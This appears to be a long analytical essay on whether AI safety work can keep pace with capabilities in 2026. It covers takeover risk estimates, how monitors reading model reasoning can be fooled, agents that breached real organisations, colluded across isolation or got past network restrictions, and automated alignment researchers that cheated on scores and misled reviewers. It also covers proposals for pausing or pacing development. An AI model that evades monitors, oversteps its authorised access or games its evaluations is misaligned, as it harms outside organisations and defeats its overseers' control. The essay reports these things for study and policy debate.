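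More broadly, Christiano concludes that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. His often-quoted figure of 50 per cent applies only if companies build AI in the fastest and easiest way they can. He hopes the real probability is much lower, and says that any number is a subjective opinion. The most speculative part of his argument is the step from cheating on tests to seizing power. A model that pursues a high score might try to control whatever produces the score, but it might also just cheat in much smaller ways.

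The companies' own assessments give his basic worry some support. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5.5 as "low" in its system card, up from "very low" for Claude Opus 5. METR's risk ratings for automated research also rose, from very low for Opus 4.6 to low for the July models.

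Anthropic estimates that the overall risk from its models has risen. If alignment were keeping pace with capability, that risk would stay level or fall. The worse rating does not prove that newer models are more inclined to misbehave, because risk also depends on how much damage a model could do, and Anthropic may simply have become less certain.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Developers can watch for bad behaviour that training fails to prevent. Today's models write out much of their reasoning before they act, so another AI can read it and alert a person to any problems.

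In early 2026 a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026), the researcher played the role of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attack almost immediately. METR concluded that current models, which do much of their planning in writing, would find such an attack very hard.

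This is good news as long as models plan in writing that a monitor can understand. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning became harder to monitor. The condition behind METR's reassurance can therefore weaken from one model to the next, and a company that relies on it needs to check it for each new model. OpenAI's report doesn't mean that Anthropic's monitors have stopped working, since Astra is a different company's model.

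Monitors also have to be capable enough to understand what they read. METR gave agents a hidden task alongside an assigned one and had a second model try to detect the hidden task. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) shows that the monitor's success rate depended on how strong it was relative to the agent. This makes a company's newest model especially hard to monitor, because the company has no stronger model to use. It can use older models or copies of the newest one, but a copy could have the same flaws as the model it monitors.

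Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become "extremely hard" for humans to follow, according to BetaKit (2026), so developers would have to depend on AI to measure and review other AI. That would work badly if the systems under review were good at disguising what they did.

### Agents that reached real systems

Containment should limit the damage when alignment and monitoring fail. In 2026 it failed repeatedly at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

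The largest incident was from 11 to 13 July, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. METR later found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

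The agents seem to have acted mainly to find out how the test scored them. This closely fits Christiano's account, in which the incident followed almost the same progression as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome or aim for complete control. Those exceptions are very large, but hundreds of agents cooperated in something nobody had asked for, which makes it harder to assume that many copies of a model will keep one another in check.

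The table lists the incidents for which both the timing and the response are known. The details of Anthropic's breaches come from Anadolu Agency, and those of the September incident from the Press Trust of India.

| When | What happened | When it came to light | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Three Anthropic models breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training environments for several weeks |
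| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test | OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | OpenAI moved to contain the agents and later paused some training for two weeks |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent in training got past network restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot | OpenAI disclosed it by 25 September | OpenAI stopped that training run and announced a wider pause for its most capable models |

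Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

Some of these failures look like ordinary engineering mistakes, which would make them embarrassing but relatively easy to fix. Anthropic's tests, for example, were misconfigured, and companies know how to configure a network properly. OpenAI also seems to have responded faster over time. It disclosed the September incident within five days, and the harm was much smaller than in July.

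But an agent still escaped in September, after OpenAI had had two months and every reason to tighten its controls. More capable models will also find mistakes that weaker ones missed, so a level of care that was adequate last year may not be adequate now. The incidents in the table all occurred during tests or training, before companies' safeguards for public products could help. A company that plans to automate its research will have its most capable models do most of their work in these internal settings.

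Incident counts are a poor way to compare companies, because a developer that monitored its agents less and published nothing would have a lower count. Zvi writes that Anthropic's August report revealed a lot of information, some of it alarming, that the company did not have to disclose.

### Staff and money

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of AI companies' spending that goes to safety. The companies don't report it in a form that outsiders can compare, and if they did, safetywashing could inflate the figure. The available figures are rough substitutes.

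The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2 per cent of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. The estimate is out of date and leaves out unpublished work inside companies.

METR's eleven-week investigation of Anthropic used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), so there was the equivalent of one full-time investigator for roughly every 2,100 employees. Anthropic has many safety researchers of its own, so the ratio doesn't measure its total safety effort, but it does indicate how few outsiders have been in a position to check its claims.

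Money is unlikely to be the main constraint on safety work at Anthropic. The company raised $81.3 billion in its stock market debut in November and another $26 billion in a private share sale. Spending 1 per cent of the total on safety would come to more than $1 billion. But more funding can't immediately supply experienced researchers or shorten a six-month trial.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies' efforts in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. No company received better than a D for existential safety, which includes a company's plans for controlling AI at least as capable as people. The grades are less objective than they look, because they reflect the opinions of a panel of experts and the institute has long wanted companies to slow down.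 More companies now have written plans, and the International AI Safety Report counted twelve that published or updated a safety framework for their most advanced models in 2025. But Anthropic has had such a plan since 2023, and its agents still reached real systems.

### Safeguards that were ready, and failures that companies caught

OpenAI's handling of its cybersecurity thresholds is the clearest recent case of safeguards being in place before a model's public release. In February 2026, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High level. About seven months later, on 1 September, it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. It began releasing Astra two days after that. The public version refused advanced cybersecurity requests, and only a small group of testers was to have the model's full abilities.

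The internal deadline was different, because a Critical model needs safeguards during development too. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that level for Astra, and it paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. Some work had evidently gone ahead without them. The model therefore existed before all its safeguards were in place, although OpenAI could reply that it was being careful by acting on a suspicion.

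Even some severe critics accept that safeguards for the public have largely worked. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi grants that in practice they solve most of the problems of today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects. He still calls Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate", because he doesn't expect methods that work on today's systems to be enough for superintelligence. Both judgements can be right, because a filter has to stop people from getting dangerous help, which is much easier than making sure a system cleverer than its developers shares their goals.

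The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence of progress. OpenAI's tests found the problem in time to protect the public, and the company acted on the result despite some disadvantage to itself. But the problem was that the model did not reliably stay within its instructions, so alignment had not kept pace in this case, even though testing had. Withholding the model from the public also does not in itself make it safer for OpenAI to use internally.

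Outside reviewers have gained more access. Since October 2025, METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and its monitoring software. During one of the earlier reviews, METR's questions helped Anthropic notice internal misunderstandings about how its training might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, which improved a safeguard before it failed.

The terms of access have varied widely. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers saw only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the later investigation of automated research, METR received far more data but had to leave out most of the best evidence. Amodei says that evaluators with access similar to an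 employee's have now begun work at Anthropic. They should be able to notice problems sooner than a reviewer who reads a finished report, but this helps only if someone is willing to delay a model in response.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of the company's seven directors, is supposed to make such decisions easier. Zvi notes that it could also have requested an external review of the August risk report but had not. The trust can be dissolved if all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders agree. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a model a couple of months for extra tests, founders and employees could combine to neutralise the trust's control. The employees who might have to decide on such a delay own shares worth an estimated $232 billion.

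## Can AI do the safety research in time?

More funding can't quickly produce experienced safety researchers, but AI might be able to do much of their work. The hope is that whatever speeds up capability research will speed up safety research too. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) writes that the most frightening scenarios are those where capability research runs at machine speed while safety research is still limited by a small number of slow humans.

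The modern plan starts with AI that is only about as good at research as the best people, unlike Good's circular plan to let the machine explain how to control it. AI at that level should be easier to align than a superintelligence, and people can still check much of what it produces. Many fast copies could then work on aligning a slightly more capable successor, and so on.

### OpenAI's Superalignment plan

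OpenAI adopted this plan in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team that would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and use it to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The team would use AI to help people judge work that was too hard for them to judge alone. It would also train some misaligned models to see whether its methods detected them.

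OpenAI promised the project 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after less than a year, when both of its leaders had resigned and about 25 members remained. Six people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to 20 per cent. According to one of them, OpenAI never explained whether the promise meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year or almost nothing until the fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but when the team was disbanded it said it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research, according to *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (Axios, 2024).

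OpenAI kept the idea after the team ended. SiliconANGLE reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to develop better safeguards with the automated AI researcher it is building. OpenAI also uses an extra 20 per cent of computing power for safety monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The percentage matches the old one, but this computing power is for monitoring models rather than finding new ways to align them.

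In March 2026, Anthropic published *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), which describes an agent that reduces failures such as political bias with little human help. A month later, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reported on nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that looked for ways to train a strong model using a much weaker one as its teacher. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for an AI they can't fully supervise. Each method is scored on a scale where 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 means it does as well as it could.

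Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which they had worked on. But Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own production system. Some of the copies also cheated. One skipped the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose whichever answer was most common.

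### Ten failures with a score

In the largest test so far, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models (roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters). Anthropic published the paper in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The researchers later gave it a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

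| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
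| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a measure of the goal instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five copies of Claude worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip and shared the result with the others. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions. To enforce this, another copy of Claude read their code before it ran.

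The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If a model scores 40 out of 100 before training and 85 afterwards, the method has closed 45 of the missing 60 points, or 75 per cent. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the scores with a geometric mean. A method that closes 80, 80 and 5 per cent of three gaps gets 32 per cent, compared with 55 under an ordinary average. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved gets zero. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

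The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the top method also improved a benchmark that Claude had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose to test further worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and reduced almost every failure in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour from a model. These results make it unlikely that Claude had merely learned to pass particular tests.

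Most of the methods refined published ideas. For sycophancy, 98 per cent used the same known technique, in which a model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review in one run, the score fell from 29 to 21 per cent. A single run is weak evidence, but it suggests the automated researchers still depend on what people have already discovered.

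Their most ambitious experiment used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65 per cent of the gap, while the released model closed 72 per cent. The comparison favours Sonnet 5 because it was optimising for the same kind of Petri audit that determined the score, and because Anthropic's full training has to deal with far more than ten failures.

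### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Each copy of Claude cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a person.

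Neither Anthropic nor the paper presents this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test an idea and improve it. This matters a lot under such strict scoring. If a promising method slightly damaged the model's mathematics, Claude could notice and fix it, but a human idea with the same fault scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

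Claude's result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it is. If 150 equally good methods had random measurement errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Anthropic's headline figures for deception also exaggerate Claude's lead over the humans, because they compare Claude's 85 per cent with the average human idea's 20 per cent. Anthropic also says that Claude did 20 per cent better than the best human idea, so at least one person had closed well over half of the gap without running any experiments.

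In another test, giving Claude a human idea as a starting point did not improve its results. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), however, concludes that people still play a pivotal part in coming up with ideas for new benchmarks. The two findings are compatible, because people had already chosen the failures and built the benchmarks before Claude began. Claude seems to need little help improving a score, but the test did not cover deciding what to score.

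No independent team appears to have replicated the August experiment. *ReSI* (2026) extends it with a repeated cycle of automated safety experiments, in which each change must pass a fixed test.

### How much faster could safety research go?

Suppose AI does 70 per cent of safety work ten times as fast, and people still do the other 30 per cent at their old speed. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 7 days of AI work and 30 days of human judgement, or 37 in total, which is 2.7 times as fast. Even if the AI part took no time, the project would still need 30 days, so it could never go more than 3.3 times as fast.

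| Share that people must do | AI does the rest 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 30% | 2.7 times | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 17 times | 20 times |

When AI does 70 per cent of the work ten times as fast, the 30 per cent left to people takes up 81 per cent of the time. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort as automation progresses. Checking AI's work may also take longer than checking a colleague's. If it took twice as long, the project would need 67 days, which is only 1.5 times as fast as without AI.

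If people had to do only 10 per cent of capability work, it would go 5.3 times as fast, about twice the speedup for safety work. In the earlier example of a three-year safety project and a dangerous capability four years away, the capability would then arrive after 9 months and the safety method after a little over 13. If people had to do 30 per cent of both kinds of research, the method would be ready more than four months before the capability. The two would arrive at the same time if people did about 20 per cent of the capability work and 30 per cent of the safety work.

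Nobody has measured these shares, but capability research probably needs less human judgement than safety research. A developer can train a model, check its benchmark score and try again. Safety researchers can test for jailbreaks this way, but not for whether a model would seize power if it had a real opportunity. However, capability research may have to wait for large experiments, whereas each attempt in the August study took only half an hour on one chip. Safety research may not keep this advantage. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, and they worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability.

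### Mistakes that reviewers miss

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the most detailed case against the plan. It argues that the plan could fail even if the automated researchers don't try to sabotage anything. Before deploying a new model, people need to estimate how likely it is to be pursuing a hidden goal. They can't measure this directly, so they have to judge it from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Human judgement on such questions is often wrong, and AI trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make mistakes those reviewers don't notice.

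Some mistakes may also be unlike any that a person would make. For example, an AI doing safety research might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it was in a test. In most sciences, later experiments expose errors, as they did with the nineteenth-century belief that light travels through an invisible ether. In alignment research, an error might not be exposed until a dangerous model has been released.

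Combining the evidence from many papers is another problem. Suppose people think there is an even chance that a model is pursuing a hidden goal, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1 per cent. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it is false and the papers are worthless, the probability is still about 5 per cent. Copies of one AI are especially likely to share assumptions, so a thousand of their papers might add little to the first ten.

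The best reply is that checking is often easier than inventing. A reviewer who would never have thought of a training method can still run it on new tests, as Chen and colleagues did. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people are fairly good at evaluating. He proposes automating that part first, then using it to develop better ways to check the rest. For instance, one team could hide errors in a set of papers, and another could measure how many of those errors reviewers find with different kinds of AI help. Bowkis and colleagues also recommend this experiment.

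This is a good reply for failures that people already know how to test for. It is much weaker for an overall judgement that a model is safe, because there is no known correct answer to check it against. After its models breached real organisations in 2026, Anthropic found that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for those behaviours. Even if an automated researcher had raised the old audit scores to 100 per cent, the problem might have remained.

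### Researchers with the same flaw

Christiano thinks current training encourages AIs to pursue high scores, which would make them a risky choice for a job that consists of raising safety scores. Among the 1,601 methods in the August study, Chen and colleagues found 39 cases of cheating, or 2.4 per cent. Most involved rerunning the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In others, Claude made training data that imitated a benchmark, or it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of these cases became a method that the paper reported.

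That rate is low, but it counts only what a monitor found, mainly by reading Claude's reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating and warns that this may not be true of future models. AI may not be a dependable judge of other AI's research either. *Aligning Autoresearch* tests whether research agents can locate this kind of cheating, and current agents don't do it well enough. A model with a hidden goal could do something worse than cheat, such as sabotage the research or withhold its best ideas.

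Developers can reduce this risk by giving the work to a weaker model that they have better reason to trust. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 suggests that a weaker model can be useful, but Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker. It scored 156 on the ECI, and the version it was aligning scored 158, a gap of less than two months at the recent rate of progress. This doesn't show that a much weaker model could align a superintelligence, though a long chain of models, each aligning a slightly stronger one, might be able to.

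Errors can accumulate along such a chain. If each model has a 95 per cent chance of aligning the next one properly, and the chances are independent, all ten steps in a ten-step chain succeed about 60 per cent of the time. A weaker model may also have learned the same bad habits as the stronger model it helps align, since the same company trained both in similar ways, so being weaker does not by itself make it trustworthy.

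### Help that arrives late

AI that can do the hardest safety research may not exist until capability research is already moving very fast. Some of the worst failures may appear first in the most capable models, which would leave little time to study them. Chen and colleagues point out that their automated researchers have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

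Carlsmith is more hopeful about the timing. He expects any AI that could escape human control to be able to do alignment research as well as the best people, so developers would probably have AI with that research ability for some time before they lost control. But they might have it for only a few weeks, and they would need to use it for safety straight away.

A developer could make the most of that time by assigning more of its AI labour to safety. Safety research now receives a small fraction of the human workforce, but it could receive a larger fraction of a million automated researchers. As in Li and colleagues' growth model, this could provide more time without changing whether safety or capabilities research eventually pulls ahead.

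More AI labour also does little to speed up the part that people must do. In the example with a 30 per cent human share, ten times as much AI labour would raise the speed of safety research from 2.7 to at most 3.3 times its old pace. Reducing the human share from 30 to 15 per cent would raise it to 4.3 times, without any extra AI labour. The extra labour would therefore be most useful for finding reliable ways to check research with less human effort. Superalignment was supposed to do this kind of work, and a company in a close race would have to give such work computing power just when capability research could make the most use of that power.

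## Can development be slowed until safety catches up?

If safety research can't speed up enough, the alternative is to slow capability research. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Some people want to go further and pause development until certain safeguards work, or halt it with no planned end.

### Proposals from pacing to a ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but they carried on. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a pause made little sense then because there was no good way to use the time. He compares studying alignment in those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so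 researchers can study those problems directly. His point about experiments is fair, but companies and governments could have used the time to improve security and outside testing, which didn't require more capable models.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check how it trains and protects its models.
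2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI promised to match it. The second step is harder because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, and Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had already raised the possibility of a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting, though rivals might struggle to agree on one. Amodei's essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from AI company employees.

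OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI argues that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if nobody understood what it was doing. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* points out that OpenAI, unlike Amodei, suggests no way to enforce them.

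Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, so that they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down sharply later, when it matters most. His third Hinton Lecture covered measures from transparency and shared safety standards to international coordination. Zvi reports that Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. The AI Futures Project's forecasters would ideally like an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

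The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international halt to work towards superintelligence. Its researchers have proposed that the United States and China lead an agreement to limit the size of training runs and track AI chips. In Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

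### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, but neither stopped all of it.

| Company | What it held back | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | An unreleased model escaped its sandbox | Two weeks for most of it; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent got past network restrictions | No announced end |
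| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next generation of models | To protect the weights better and improve alignment | At least six weeks, until January |
| Anthropic, by 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Its filters for misuse needed improvement | Until the filters improve |

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources towards safety during the August pause. According to Webtekno, it is unclear whether the September pause has ended. OpenAI says the pause came at a "real competitive cost".

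Amodei says no security incident prompted Anthropic's delay, and that the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. The transfers may matter more than the delay because they also add to safety research.

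A six-week delay is more significant than it sounds because, at the pace METR estimated for October, Anthropic makes as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in eleven. But the delay applies only to pretraining, and Anthropic can keep improving its existing models by other methods, so the actual loss of progress is probably smaller.

Critics suspect that Anthropic missed a deadline and presented the delay as restraint. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, repeats that accusation but also notes that Anthropic's share prospectus had disclosed in late October a delay of more than a month, so the company didn't invent the explanation for Amodei's November essay. Outsiders still can't tell whether the company would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

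METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and the finding covers the weeks after the essay in which Amodei first called for a slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after that essay and two more models on 9 November. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, a senior product manager at the company, told CNBC.

Penn's answer is consistent with the essay, which says pacing does not mean halting training, but doesn't explain how a company that has doubled its speed is pacing itself. METR's investigation ended in October, so it can't show whether the later measures work. If they do, the growth of Anthropic's capability index should slow in 2027.

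Even a real slowdown at two companies may do little to slow the industry. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's recent leap to self-improvement, according to Constantin.

### A speed limit for the feedback loop

Anthropic has also started an experiment aimed at recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety researchers can use the model immediately. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, with an expert agency able to extend the wait. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

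Li and colleagues' growth model gives some idea of what such a wait would do. A fixed delay rules out a singularity in the model, but the number of zeros in the efficiency figure still ends up doubling at regular intervals. If d is the delay, that interval is

d × ln 2 ÷ ln r

The table applies this formula with r = 1.39. The last column assumes that training and deployment already delay each improvement by three months.

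| Required wait | Interval with no other delay | Interval with three months' other delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | Runaway | 6.4 months |
| 14 days | 1 month | 7.3 months |
| 60 days | 4.2 months | 10.6 months |
| 90 days | 6.3 months | 12.6 months |

Anthropic's 14-day delay would hardly matter if each generation took months anyway. A 90-day delay would roughly halve the pace. Neither delay alone would keep runaway progress manageable, since even in the slowest case efficiency would rise from 100 times to 100 million times its starting level in about two years.

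For people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming, delaying the use of AI in AI research has the advantage that it would barely slow progress if AI adds little to that research. The delay slows progress most when AI is doing the most to speed up its own development, which is when slowing down is most useful.

The rule depends on what counts as a new frontier model. A company could make many small updates, none of which seemed to advance the frontier, or use a half-trained model before the period set by the rule began. Any law would have to cover these cases.

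### What would a few extra years buy?

Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion that slowing AI development would only delay an intelligence explosion. He says halving the pace of progress would move it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, and that we could use the extra years to see loved ones and try new restaurants. He thinks only a complete halt could prevent the explosion, and he doesn't believe anyone could arrange one.

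His dates are reasonable, but they leave out what safety researchers could do before the threshold. Suppose the threshold is two years away at today's pace, and capability research slows to half speed. The table shows how much safety work people could finish before the threshold, measured in years at today's speed.

| Time to the threshold, before and after slowing | Safety work before slowing | After slowing, safety at full speed | After slowing, safety at 75% | After slowing, safety at half speed |
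|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years, then 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 years, then 10 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 |

Without a slowdown, a safety method that needs three years of work would be ready a year after AI reaches the nearer threshold. With a slowdown, it would be ready a year early if safety research continues at full speed, and just in time at 75 per cent. If safety research also slows to half speed, the method would be only two thirds finished when AI reaches the threshold, the same as without a slowdown. The method would be ready for the later threshold in every case. Extra time therefore helps more with work that would otherwise just miss the deadline than with a problem that needs decades or one that nobody knows how to solve.

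Safety research could slow too. A pause that covers evaluation and tool use, as OpenAI's did in September, can interrupt safety experiments, and companies might cut safety budgets if they earned less. Moving staff to safety work speeds up safety research instead.

Slower AI progress would also delay better AI assistants for safety researchers, but this doesn't cancel the benefit of the extra time. Halving the pace of capability progress would give researchers twice as long with each generation of assistant. If the speed of safety research depends only on how capable the assistants are, researchers would finish twice as much work before AI reaches any given capability threshold.

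The same reasoning affects when to pause. If AI help doubles the speed of safety research every year, a six-month pause two years from now would produce four times as much research as one today. But a developer that waits has to recognise the right moment and be able to stop when the commercial and military reasons to continue are strongest. For this reason, it makes sense to slow down early to build the means of stopping later, as Christiano proposes.

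Smith also argues that an intelligence explosion would immediately outpace alignment research, and that the superintelligence would then determine its own alignment. He is probably right if people slow development only until the explosion starts. A waiting period between generations of AI would still apply during the explosion, and a longer one would give alignment research more time. But a government would have to enforce the wait while AI was advancing very quickly.

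### What happens when a pause ends?

A pause in training does not stop people from building chips. When the pause ends, developers could use all the chips they had accumulated and make a sudden jump in AI capabilities, a problem known as compute overhang.

The table shows its approximate size in ECI points, using the growth rates from the earlier calculations. For comparison, the leading score normally rises by 14 to 16 points a year.

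| What continues during a one-year pause | Growth in effective computing power | Jump after the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production only | 3.3 times | 8 points |
| Chips, and algorithm research at small scale | 5 times | 10 points |
| Chips, and algorithm research at its usual pace | 10 times | 15 points |

The middle row uses Gundlach's finding that algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. In the last row, a year-long ban on large training runs delays capability by a year, but almost all of that delay disappears in the next generation.

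Such a pause would still give safety researchers a year. In this calculation, the models after the pause would be no more capable than they would have been without it, but they would arrive in one large step, with no intermediate models on which to test safeguards. Slowing down steadily would avoid this, as would a rule that training runs may grow only gradually after a pause. The table may exaggerate the jump, because investors might buy fewer chips if they expected a long pause. Anthropic's six weeks would add about 15 per cent to the stock of chips, worth roughly one point.

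### Could anyone check?

OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A company that slows down without knowing this may be overtaken by one that doesn't slow down. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a promise to slow down would be worth little unless others could detect cheating within weeks.

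Embedded evaluators, who work inside AI companies much as bank supervisors work inside banks, are the most practical answer so far. Since mid-October, six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models with employee-like privileges, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But Zvi says that companies have not delivered the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators can't confirm that training work has stopped if they aren't able to see it.

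Choosing what to measure is also hard. OpenAI favours basing thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Epoch AI attributes the industry's acceleration in 2024 to such techniques, so a limit based only on perplexity could have missed it. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, which come from its internal code.

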